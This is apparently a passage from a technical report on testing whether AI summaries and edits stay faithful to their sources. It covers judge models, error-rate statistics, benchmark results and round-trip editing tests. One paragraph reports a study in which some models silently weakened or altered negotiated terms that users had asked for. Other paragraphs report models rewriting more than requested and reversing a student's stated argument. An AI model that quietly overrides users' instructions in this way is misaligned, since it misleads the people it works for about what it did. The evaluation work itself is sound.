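Another way to improve a judge is to show it examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a judge that reads several summaries of a source, in which people have marked the errors, before it grades a new summary of the same source. This judge agreed with human labels much better than judges without examples. The method suits a benchmark, where the sources stay the same from year to year. The emergency office receives a new report each time, so it would have no marked summaries of that report to show the judge.

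### Checking for omissions and overstatement

Scoring claim by claim favors vague responses. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" contains nothing false but is useless. In their benchmark, the judges separately assess whether a response addresses the request, and one that doesn't counts as a failure. This catches the most obvious evasions, but a summary that looks complete and omits one important fact will still pass.

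To catch a missing fact, someone has to read the source before seeing any summary and list the facts that a summary must keep. Item 6 of the constraint for the emergency office already contains such a list. Where no list exists, *The FACTS Leaderboard* offers a usable design in its benchmark for questions about images. Annotators list the facts relevant to each question and mark some as essential. An automatic judge then decides separately whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything.

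Which model scores better can depend on whether a test measures missing facts or contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 59%, whereas GPT-5's figures were 60% and 65%. The automatic judge flagged 83% of the responses that people considered incomplete, but about a third of its flags were wrong. The questions were about pictures and sometimes needed outside knowledge, so these numbers may not hold for summaries.

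A second method uses questions and answers, as Ryou and colleagues did for enlarged photographs. The tester writes questions from the summary to check for additions and alterations, and from the source to check for omissions. For example, "Who was on the second coach?" can be answered from the report but not from the summary above. Someone still has to choose the questions, because almost any summary will leave out the answer to "How far from Easton did the coaches collide?"

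Overstatement needs its own check because it often comes from dropping a few words. Suppose a study reports that "in this trial, 62% of the 120 adults who took the drug slept better", and a summary says "the drug helps people sleep". The summary gets the topic, the direction of the effect and most of the vocabulary right, but it omits the share who slept better, the number of people, their age group and the fact that this was a single trial. A tester can list each finding's limits (who, how many, what dose, how long, how certain) and check whether the summary keeps each one.

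*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. It counted three shifts: from the people studied to people in general, from the past tense to the present, and from a description of results to a recommendation. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, made claims broader than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. When models were told to avoid inaccuracies, their summaries were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralize as when they were simply asked for a summary.

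They also compared the models with people who had summarized scientific articles. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as nearly five times more likely, which confuses odds with probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalization, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the model summaries did, less than three times the human rate.

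"Exercise lowered blood pressure" describes what happened to some people, while "exercise lowers blood pressure" is about everyone. Many readers would take the two to mean much the same, but a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell which one the original said. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones. All ten date from early 2025 or before, so that trend may not have continued.

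### Turning flags into an error rate

A tester who has counted the bad claims still has to work out what the count means for whole summaries. If each sentence has a 1% chance of an error and a summary has 20 sentences, the chance that all 20 are sound is

0.99^20 = 0.818

so about 18% of summaries contain at least one error. To keep 95% of such summaries clean, the rate per sentence would have to be below 0.26%, or about one sentence in 390.

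This assumes that errors are independent. If one garbled table causes five errors in the same summary, the same number of bad sentences affects fewer summaries. It is therefore worth counting the affected summaries directly too.

A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence than it seems, as with the single test of the Lucis software in *Swinton*. Even 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

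If the 300 trials were sentences from 15 long summaries, an error rate of 1% per sentence is still possible, and at that rate 18% of summaries would contain an error. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of summaries have an error takes about 59 flawless ones, or nearly 1,200 sentences. The reports being summarized also have to be typical. A thousand flawless summaries of minor accidents would be weak evidence of how the system handles a fire with three conflicting casualty counts.

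An automatic checker can read far more sentences than a person, but its own errors distort the result. Suppose that 5% of sentences are fabricated. The checker has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the fabricated sentences, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of the sound ones. For 10,000 sentences, the counts are:

| | Fabricated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
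| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The checker flags 13.5% of the sentences as fabricated, nearly three times the true rate of 5%, so its flag rate is a poor estimate of the fabrication rate. Only 400 of its 1,350 flags (30%) are correct. It is still useful as a filter, because only 1.2% of the sentences it doesn't flag are fabricated, compared with 5% of all sentences.

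As summarizers improve, a growing share of a checker's flags will be false, even if the checker itself doesn't change. On the data from Ding and colleagues, where about one sentence in six was unfaithful, 70% of GPT-5's flags were right. Its scores imply that it correctly passed about 94% of the faithful sentences (its specificity). If it checked a better summarizer, with unfaithful content in 5% of sentences, only 38% of its flags would be right.

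If the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity, a standard formula recovers the true rate p from the flagged share f:

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%.

When errors are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity were 92% instead of 90%, the same 13.5% flag rate would mean a fabrication rate of 7.6%, and if it were 88%, the rate would be 2.2%. To estimate the specificity to within two percentage points, the tester needs about 860 sentences that people have already checked and found sound, preferably from the same kind of document.

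Often it is easier to have people check a random sample from each group. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the flagged sentences and find 60 fabrications (30%), then read 400 of the unflagged ones and find 5 (1.25%). The estimate is

0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.0125 = 0.051

or about 5%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. Six hundred sentences chosen at random from the whole set would give a margin of about 1.7 points, so the checker has saved some work. The larger advantage is that the estimate no longer depends on error rates measured on somebody else's documents. Leaving out the unflagged sentences would be a mistake, because they contain a fifth of the fabrications.

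### Results on source-grounded benchmarks

The relevant benchmarks supply the source document. Many tests of "hallucination" have a model answer questions from memory, so they can't measure whether it is faithful to a source.

Vectara, which sells hallucination detectors, runs one of the best-known tests for hallucinations in summaries. In the version it introduced in late 2025, each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), on subjects from sport to medicine and law. The prompt instructs the model to use only information from the article, make no inferences and keep the summary within 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

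Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. The far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Rates were higher for technical and longer articles.

These scores do not establish that stronger models are less faithful. Each score is per summary, so it depends on length. If two models had the same error rate per sentence, but one wrote about four times as many sentences, its score would be 13.6% when the other's was 3.3%. Vectara reports average summary length alongside the scores, and readers should check it before comparing two models. The ban on inference could also penalize a model for summing 12 and 15. Ding and colleagues' labels make this plausible for GPT-5, since 6% of its sentences were unfaithful and another 16% fell in a gray zone, which a detector has to classify as either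 faithful or unfaithful.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately, so a model can't improve its score by declining to summarize hard articles. But the benchmark does not measure omissions, so a model that returned one accurate sentence per article would score very well.

FACTS Grounding, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that supplies a document, has people write requests for summaries, rewrites and answers based on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes if every claim that needs support has it and the response addresses the request. The leaderboard's headline score averages this result with three others, including a test of trivia from memory, and the difference is large:

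| Model | Headline score | Grounding only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall score of these six models but the second-highest score for grounding. Claude 4.5 Opus scored lower than o3 overall but far higher when given a document. Someone choosing a summarizer by overall score could easily pick the wrong model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the two judges, so its own score may be biased.

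In the test on 320 responses, the GPT-5 judge flagged 36% and the Gemini judge 23%, whereas people found unsupported content in 21%. The judges' average was therefore about eight percentage points too high, so a score of about 70 does not mean that people would find fault with 30% of the responses. The true grounding rates are probably somewhat higher than the table suggests, but there is no simple way to correct the final scores because they also count evasive responses as failures.

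The two benchmarks give Gemini 3 Pro failure rates of 13.6% and 31%, so a failure rate means little without the benchmark's definition of failure. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores are now more useful for understanding the tests than for choosing a model. A developer would learn more by running 200 of the office's own reports through the system it plans to use.

### What the study of news assistants measured

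The figure that journalists quote most often comes from broadcasters. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) lists 22 participating organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

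- 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

Gemini's answers had significant issues 76% of the time, compared with an average of about 35% for the other three assistants, if each of the four contributed a quarter of the answers. Sourcing accounted for most of the gap. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and fewer than 25% of those from each of the others.

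The 45% figure describes answers to news questions, though people sometimes cite it as the rate at which AI distorts the articles it summarizes. The journalists asked questions such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", an example from DW, without supplying an article. The assistant had to find and choose its own sources, then report what they contained. When ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death, the answer was inaccurate, but it may have matched an old article. A missing attribution is also a fault in a news answer, even though the text may be faithful to its source.

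A misleading attribution is closer to fabrication. But the journalists would have had to check each claim against the cited article to calculate a faithfulness rate.

The study also used only 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*. An assistant that misunderstands one of them in French may well misunderstand it in German, so 3,000 answers to a few dozen questions carry less information than answers to 3,000 different questions would. The graders worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, although their knowledge of the stories made them better qualified than most annotators.

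The study is good evidence about the whole product as the public used it in mid-2025. An earlier BBC study found significant issues in more than half of the answers, so there had been some improvement. The later study provides no usable error rate for a summarizer with a fixed source, but it suggests including attribution in the claim check. "Police said the driver may have fallen asleep" contains two claims, one about the driver and one about who said it.

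### Noise or a real gray zone?

All these measurements depend on human labels, and people disagree about them. More careful annotators would remove the disagreement if it comes only from carelessness, but if it comes from ambiguous cases, no single error rate is correct.

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label 660 summaries. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly bad, but dropped to 0.58 when they also counted a "questionable" class.

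Those figures reflect agreement after the annotators had talked. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Discussion raised it considerably, even though the researchers had encouraged annotators to keep their answers if they were confident. Much of the original disagreement was therefore probably due to oversights that are easily corrected once someone points them out, such as a missed passage or an unnoticed change of date.

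Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the low agreement and the detectors' near-chance results on this set both overstate how hard ordinary summaries are to judge.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* provides newer evidence that old labels contain mistakes. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two established datasets, then had two people review cases where the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other.

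But the design favored the models. The reviewers saw each model's written reasons but had none from the original annotators, and a confident explanation is persuasive. When the reviewers could not settle a case, a vote decided it, and the models had two of the five votes. Nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed with the original label, so errors shared by all three remained. The result shows that some of the original labels were wrong, but the true share is probably lower than 71% or 87%.

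The two reviewers agreed on 83% of the cases in the larger dataset, and they ultimately labeled 73% of all cases in that dataset as hallucinated. Two people who each chose that label at random 73% of the time would agree on 61% of cases, so the reviewers' agreement beyond chance was only a little over half of what was possible.

Annotators can agree on a wrong label, since people who share the same background knowledge can all overlook the same addition. One FaithBench passage described a Booker Prize shortlist and mentioned that it was the prize's 46th year. A summary gave the year as 2014. Every annotator accepted this, but Ding and colleagues point out that the passage never states the year and a reader would have to look it up.

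Little of the gray zone seems unavoidable, judging by Ding and colleagues' labels. They reserved "ambiguous" for sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. In one source, for example, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which could mean Turkey's airspace or the airspace the jet was in. Fewer than 1% of sentences were ambiguous in this way. Annotators can classify the 9% that depended on outside knowledge consistently once they know the rule.

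So most of the gray zone, at least in news summaries, seems to exist because no one has decided whether general knowledge counts as part of the source. The emergency office's constraint already excludes it, so its annotators would mark the year 2014 as an error. A magazine that wants its summaries to explain green jackets could decide the opposite. In both cases, annotators should agree more often than if they were only asked whether a summary was "faithful".

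The office and the magazine have to make that choice themselves, but a benchmark that serves both can report a range. Of the sentences that Ding and colleagues collected, 15% were unfaithful under a lenient policy and about 24% under a strict one. For GPT-5 alone, the range was 6% to 22%. The choice can also change how models rank. On FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only clearly bad additions counted, but tied for seventh when harmless and questionable ones counted too, because it added more true background than most other models.

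## Testing edits for changes nobody asked for

Unlike a summary, an edit should keep most of its source unchanged. Someone who asks a model to change the rent in a lease wants the new rent and otherwise the same lease. A tester therefore needs two scores for an editing system. Completion is the share of the required changes that the system made correctly, and preservation is the share of the other passages that it left unchanged.

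Suppose a lease has 200 sentences and the request affects two of them, so 198 should stay the same. Three editors return these results:

| What the editor did | Sentences right | Completion | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the lease untouched | 198 of 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Made one change and altered one other sentence | 198 of 200 | 50% | 99.5% |
| Made both changes and altered two other sentences | 198 of 200 | 100% | 99% |

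A single score of 99% doesn't distinguish these editors. Averaging completion and preservation doesn't solve the problem, because the first editor would get 50%, the same as one that made both changes and rewrote the rest of the lease. Even a separate preservation score of 99% can obscure a serious problem if the two altered sentences set the deposit and the notice period. It is safer to list the unrequested changes and judge whether each is material.

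Programmers often judge a repair only by running tests that show whether the program works. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One bug needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check and clean the input. Its version and the one-line repair both passed all five tests.

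To measure the surplus, they compare the model's repair M and the smallest repair G with the buggy program C:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here d is the number of tokens (words and symbols of code) that have to change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. In a 50-token program, if the smallest repair replaces one token and the model replaces 11, the excess is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. The average excess across 50 model settings was 0.195. When the prompt also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell to 0.131 and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. A large excess is only a reason to check the repair, because in an audit of 100 large repairs, about 18% of those that reviewers could classify were valid alternative fixes.

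A system can also fail the first duty by quietly making a change other than the one the user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 43% of the requests and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, compared with an average of 6% for the other 13 models. Some requests were for new documents, so the rates may not hold for edits. A model with a good reason to object to a 90-day payment period should keep the 90 days and add a note, as it should for a date that looks wrong.

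### Changes that a request implies

Scoring an edit requires first deciding what should change, which is sometimes harder than the scoring. For example, "Change the tenant from Alder Ltd to Cedar Ltd" requires replacing the name throughout the lease, including in the signature block, and "an Alder employee" has to become "a Cedar employee". But the premises are still on Alder Street, and a quotation from an old letter should keep the old name.

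Some changes depend on why the user wants the edit. If the tenant has only changed its name, its company registration number stays the same. If another company is taking over the lease, the number must change, but "Alder Ltd paid the deposit in 2021" must stay because Cedar didn't pay it. The instruction fits both situations, so a good editor would ask or add a note. Before running the model, a tester can sort the sentences into three lists: those that must change, those that must not, and those where either version is acceptable.

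*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests systems on artificial research papers in which every sentence has a label of this kind. In one paper, the edit reduces a collection from 215 documents to 80. Replacing the number is easy. It is harder to update the sentences that call the collection "neither tiny nor sprawling" or mention "a few hundred items", which are now wrong. Five systems correctly updated between 15% and 70.5% of such indirect sentences. Asking the best one, a Claude Opus model, to write a plan first lowered its score to 55.5%.

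Simple find-and-replace updated 75% of the dependent sentences in a mixed version of the test, so a high overall score may only show that most of the cases were easy. The problem also occurs in real papers. In an audit of 199 recent papers on language technology, 37% contained a description that depended on a number in this way.

The same difficulty arises in pictures of charts and diagrams. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels or Code?*, give the example of a dashboard that shows the values 42, 74, 86 and 95 and raises an alert above 80. If the user moves the threshold to 90, the value 86 should no longer trigger an alert, and the count of alerts should drop from two to one. On 1,573 tasks, they scored the requested change, the knock-on changes and preservation separately, each from 0 to 1:

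| System | Requested change | Knock-on changes | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, which generates a picture | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.916 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro, which generates a picture | 0.756 | 0.622 | 0.890 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes code for the picture | 0.806 | 0.664 | 0.925 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex tools | 0.825 | 0.698 | 0.957 |

All four systems did worst on knock-on changes. GPT-Image-2 was rated highest for visual quality but scored lowest on these changes. Spelling out the dependencies helped more than supplying the chart's source code, which suggests that the systems could often make the changes but failed to identify which were needed.

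These scores can also mislead, because a task that a system didn't finish in time counted as zero in every column. GLM-5.3-Flash got only 0.458 for preservation, mostly because it was too slow to finish half of its tasks. On the tasks it did finish, it got 0.919.

### Comparing two versions of a text

A program can compare two texts by their characters, structure or meaning. Changing "The tenant must pay within 30 days" to "The tenant must pay within 80 days" alters only one character, but the landlord could wait seven weeks longer for payment. Rewording the original as "Payment by the tenant is due within 30 days" alters most of the sentence but almost none of its meaning.

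A character comparison finds both changes but can't rank them. It is the right tool for passages that must stay the same word for word, since any difference is a failure. It works badly on a document the system was supposed to reword, because it marks nearly everything as changed.

A structural comparison breaks each version of the document into parts, such as clauses, parties, dates and amounts, then compares the matching parts. It can treat "£2,000" and "£2000" as equal and recognize a clause that has only moved. But it can't detect changes in anything the program didn't extract. If the program records only the number of days in the payment clause, the comparison will miss a new "not" in front of "pay".

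Comparing meaning usually requires another model to check whether the two versions make the same claims. For an edit, each version has to entail the other, because a version that dropped half of a lease could still follow from the original.

Such judges can miss a small change among many harmless ones. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one alteration in each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the meaning was the same. They then judged a version in which one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

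| Judge | Altered sentence only | Rest reworded too | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case DeepSeek noticed that "often" had become "always", called the shift minor and approved the passage. Judges using the checklist had to look at qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causes, and reject any change in certainty. The checklist probably also makes them stricter with good paraphrases. The test included no correct full paraphrases, but with the checklist GLM rejected about 10% of passages in which only the heading had changed. The rewording may also have shifted other claims, since a review of 24 passages found such shifts in 20. However, those shifts should have given the judges more reason to reject the passages.

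### When a model polishes someone's writing

People who ask for a polish usually want to keep their argument and their voice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI edits preserve them, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay by hand after feedback from an expert, which provided a human revision for comparison. Three small models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revised the same drafts with the same feedback, under instructions that ranged from general improvement to grammar only.

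The models changed the drafts more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The students' revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite of what the student wrote.

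The prompts may have caused part of this drift. In their feedback, the experts sometimes asked for better claims or evidence, which conflicts with an instruction to fix only the grammar. But feedback can't explain all of the drift, because the models shifted even further toward emotional language without it.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those without access. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some may have relied on it because they had no strong opinion. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the others. Asking users whether they like an edit is therefore a poor way to detect drift.

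A better test for a proofreading tool uses the same method as the code repairs. The tester takes a clean essay, plants ten spelling mistakes and runs the tool. The completion score is the number of mistakes the tool corrects, and any other change it makes is one nobody asked for.

### Undoing an edit

Planting mistakes requires a known correct answer, which somebody would have to write for a complicated edit. A round-trip edit avoids that work. The tester asks for a change, then asks for its inverse in a new session, and compares the result with the original. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If it made no errors, the final ledger matches the original.

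*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used this method to test 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each document had a few thousand tokens and came with related files that the model didn't need. The models made ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits. A separate program for each field then compared the result with the original. The recipe program treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but penalizes a change to 800 g.

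| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. These are losses on a weighted score, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words disappeared. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test may not predict how well a model handles a long job.

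Scores depended heavily on the field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% after 20 edits, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Edits that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, so counting the entries in a ledger would catch many of the weaker models' errors but few of the best models' errors.

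Several conditions made the losses worse for GPT-5.4:

- With documents of 1,000 tokens it scored 91.4% after 20 edits, but with 10,000 tokens it scored 59.9%.
- It scored 77.8% without the irrelevant files and 71.5% with them.
- When it could use basic tools to read files, write files and run code, it scored 68.3% instead of 71.5%.
- After 100 edits its score was down to 58.7%.

The tool result is the most surprising, since a program that replaces one line can't damage the others. But GPT-5.4 still wrote out about half of its edits itself, and the tools were simple. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce such losses by checking their work. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study and would probably lose less, given that scores rose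 from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later.

### How small losses add up

If an editor preserves 98% of a document at each step, then after 20 steps it has preserved

0.98^20 = 0.668

or about 67%. To have 98% left after 20 steps, it would have to preserve 99.9% at each one.

The measured losses were less regular. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after its first round trip. At that rate it would have scored 56% after ten, but it scored 71.5%, probably in part because a passage can't be lost twice. About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one drop that large.

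Over 20 edits, an editor that loses 2% of the document each time ends with about 67% of it, and so does one that makes 19 perfect edits and loses a third of the document in the other. The second is easier to manage because a check after each edit is likely to catch one large loss, and the user can then go back to the previous version.

### What a round trip cannot detect

A round trip measures only whether the original content is restored, so a model that ignores both instructions gets a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits for this problem, and it judged that the models had at least partly followed the instruction in 94% of them. But 17% were only partial attempts, which are easier to reverse, so some scores may be too high.

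Two errors can also cancel in a round-trip test. Suppose a British fuel log lists 10 gallons, and the user wants liters. An imperial gallon is 4.55 liters, so the answer is 45.5. If the model uses the smaller American gallon, it writes 37.9. When asked to convert back, it makes the same mistake in reverse and returns 10 gallons, so the test doesn't reveal that the liter figure is a sixth too low.

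Laban and colleagues consider such cancellation improbable because language models make random errors. That is reasonable for a skipped line or a mistyped digit, but a model that converts gallons incorrectly in one session could easily repeat the mistake in the next. To find errors like this, someone has to check a sample of the intermediate documents, which give the amounts in liters.

The method also works only for edits that a model can reverse. Nobody can recover a full report from its summary, or a writer's original phrasing from a polished version. Laban and colleagues widened the range of reversible edits by having models keep notes, such as a file recording the original order of the sections, which lets a model restore the order but not the writer's voice.

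The score also depends on the program that compares the documents. General-purpose measures were weak substitutes for the specialized programs. The best of them, a GPT-5.4 judge, explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialized scores on the harder cases, where the two versions had similar lengths. Character comparisons tended to lower scores for harmless differences, and the model judges scored documents with serious errors too highly.

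### Comparing pictures outside the edited area

For pictures, the tester first draws a mask around the area that the edit should affect, then compares everything outside it with the original. One widely used test set, PIE-Bench, supplies masks for 700 images and ten types of edit, according to *Consistent-Inversion* (2026). Three kinds of measurement are common:

- Pixel error is the average difference in brightness or color between matching pixels, often squared.
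- Perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. It is more forgiving if a texture such as grass has the same look but different blades.
- Identity similarity compares the output of a face recognition model for the face before and after the edit.

None of them measures whether a change is material. Suppose a grayscale photograph of a parked car has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the number plate covers 60 by 20 pixels. A user asks an editor to remove a bag from the pavement. One editor also turns a 3 on the plate into an 8, which darkens 40 pixels by 150 levels each. Another leaves the plate alone but brightens every pixel by 10 levels.

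| Unrequested change | Squared error, whole picture | Squared error, plate only |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 becomes an 8 | 40 × 150² / 1,000,000 = 0.9 | 40 × 150² / 1,200 = 750 |
| Everything is 10 levels brighter | 10² = 100 | 10² = 100 |

Measured over the whole picture, the brightness change produces more than 100 times the error of the false digit, although only the digit could send a parking fine to the wrong person. Any error limit loose enough to accept the brighter picture would also accept the false plate. Measuring the plate separately gives the false digit the larger error. Another fix is to subtract the average change in brightness before comparing, which would reduce the brighter picture's error to zero and barely change the digit's.

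Many generative editors redraw the entire picture to change one part of it. The result can look untouched outside the edit even though the text on a distant sign, the pattern of a tie or the shape of a nose has changed. Perceptual distance may not detect these changes if the new details have a similar texture. A face recognition model is meant to be insensitive to lighting and expression, so it could give a high similarity score even if the edit removed a person's smile.

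Software can preserve everything outside the mask exactly by copying back the original pixels. But an edit can imply changes there too. If a user removes a lamp post, its shadow also has to go, and it may fall outside the mask. If the mask is too tight, the test penalizes the editor for removing the shadow. Loosening the mask too much hides damage to whatever else it covers.

### What image benchmarks report

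Recent benchmarks increasingly score preservation separately from instruction following. According to *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), EdiVal has one score for following instructions and another for consistency. The consistency score combines pixel differences with the similarity of neural network features in the objects and background that the edit should not touch. *GEditBench v2* (2026) covers 23 editing tasks and includes a model trained to judge which of two edits is more visually consistent. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) adapts a judging prompt that covered both edit success and preservation. It removes the part about success, so the judge scores only unnecessary changes, from 0 to 10.

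*SR-Edit* (2026) reports structural similarity scores for the area outside the edit, with 1 meaning identical to the original. The older editor InstructPix2Pix scored 0.76 and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.87. A method that estimates which region the edit needs and corrects the rest raised these scores to 0.86 and 0.94. Some differences remain even then, and the scores can't distinguish noise in the sky from changed letters on a sign.

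Repeated editing degrades images more than text. Laban and colleagues ran a small version of their round-trip test on nine image models, using six sets of images. No model scored above 65% after two edits, and the best scored about 30% after 20. The image and text scores come from different comparisons, so they aren't strictly equivalent, but the gap is large.

*ACEdit* (2026) tests ten edits in a row without undoing them, because earlier benchmarks chained at most five, too few for drift to build up. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how well each method kept what the instructions didn't mention. The unmodified base model scored 3.03, the paper's own method 3.85, and one competing method 1.29. The judge also scored whether each method followed the instructions, because a method could do well on preservation by skipping edits. A whole-image rating could still miss a changed digit on a number plate,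 so anyone who edits pictures of cars should also have software read the plates before and after.

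## Testing the process that produced the output

A reviewer can compare an output with its source without knowing how the system produced the output. Forensic examiners and courts also ask about the process, and a developer can measure whether a system meets their main conditions. The forensic guidelines set no numerical thresholds for these conditions, so the pass levels below are suggestions.

| Condition | Measurement | Pass level | How a bad system can pass |
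|---|---|---|---|
| Source preserved | Share of jobs in which the stored source has the same hash as the text the model received | 100% | It stores the wrong version of the report perfectly |
| Steps recorded | Share of actual changes that the log lists, and share of log entries that describe a real change | 100% for both | A single entry reads "revised throughout" |
| Result repeatable | Share of sources on which two runs agree about every material claim | Above 99% | It makes the same mistake twice |
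| Tool validated | Highest rate of material errors consistent with a test on known cases like those in use | Below 1% | The test cases are easy, or nearly identical |
| Output labelled | Share of copies that still show the label when a reader opens them | 100% | It puts the same label on a corrected comma and an invented face |

Testers should hash the text that reached the model as well as the uploaded file. If a converter drops the header containing the date from a PDF of the report on the two coaches, the PDF's hash will still match, even though the model never receives the date.

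### Does the log match the changes?

Suppose a model changes five sentences in a lease and logs four changes, one of which it never made. The log covers three of the five real changes (60%), and three of its four entries (75%) are true. The two omissions are more dangerous than the false entry, because a reviewer who trusts the log won't check the sentences it leaves out.

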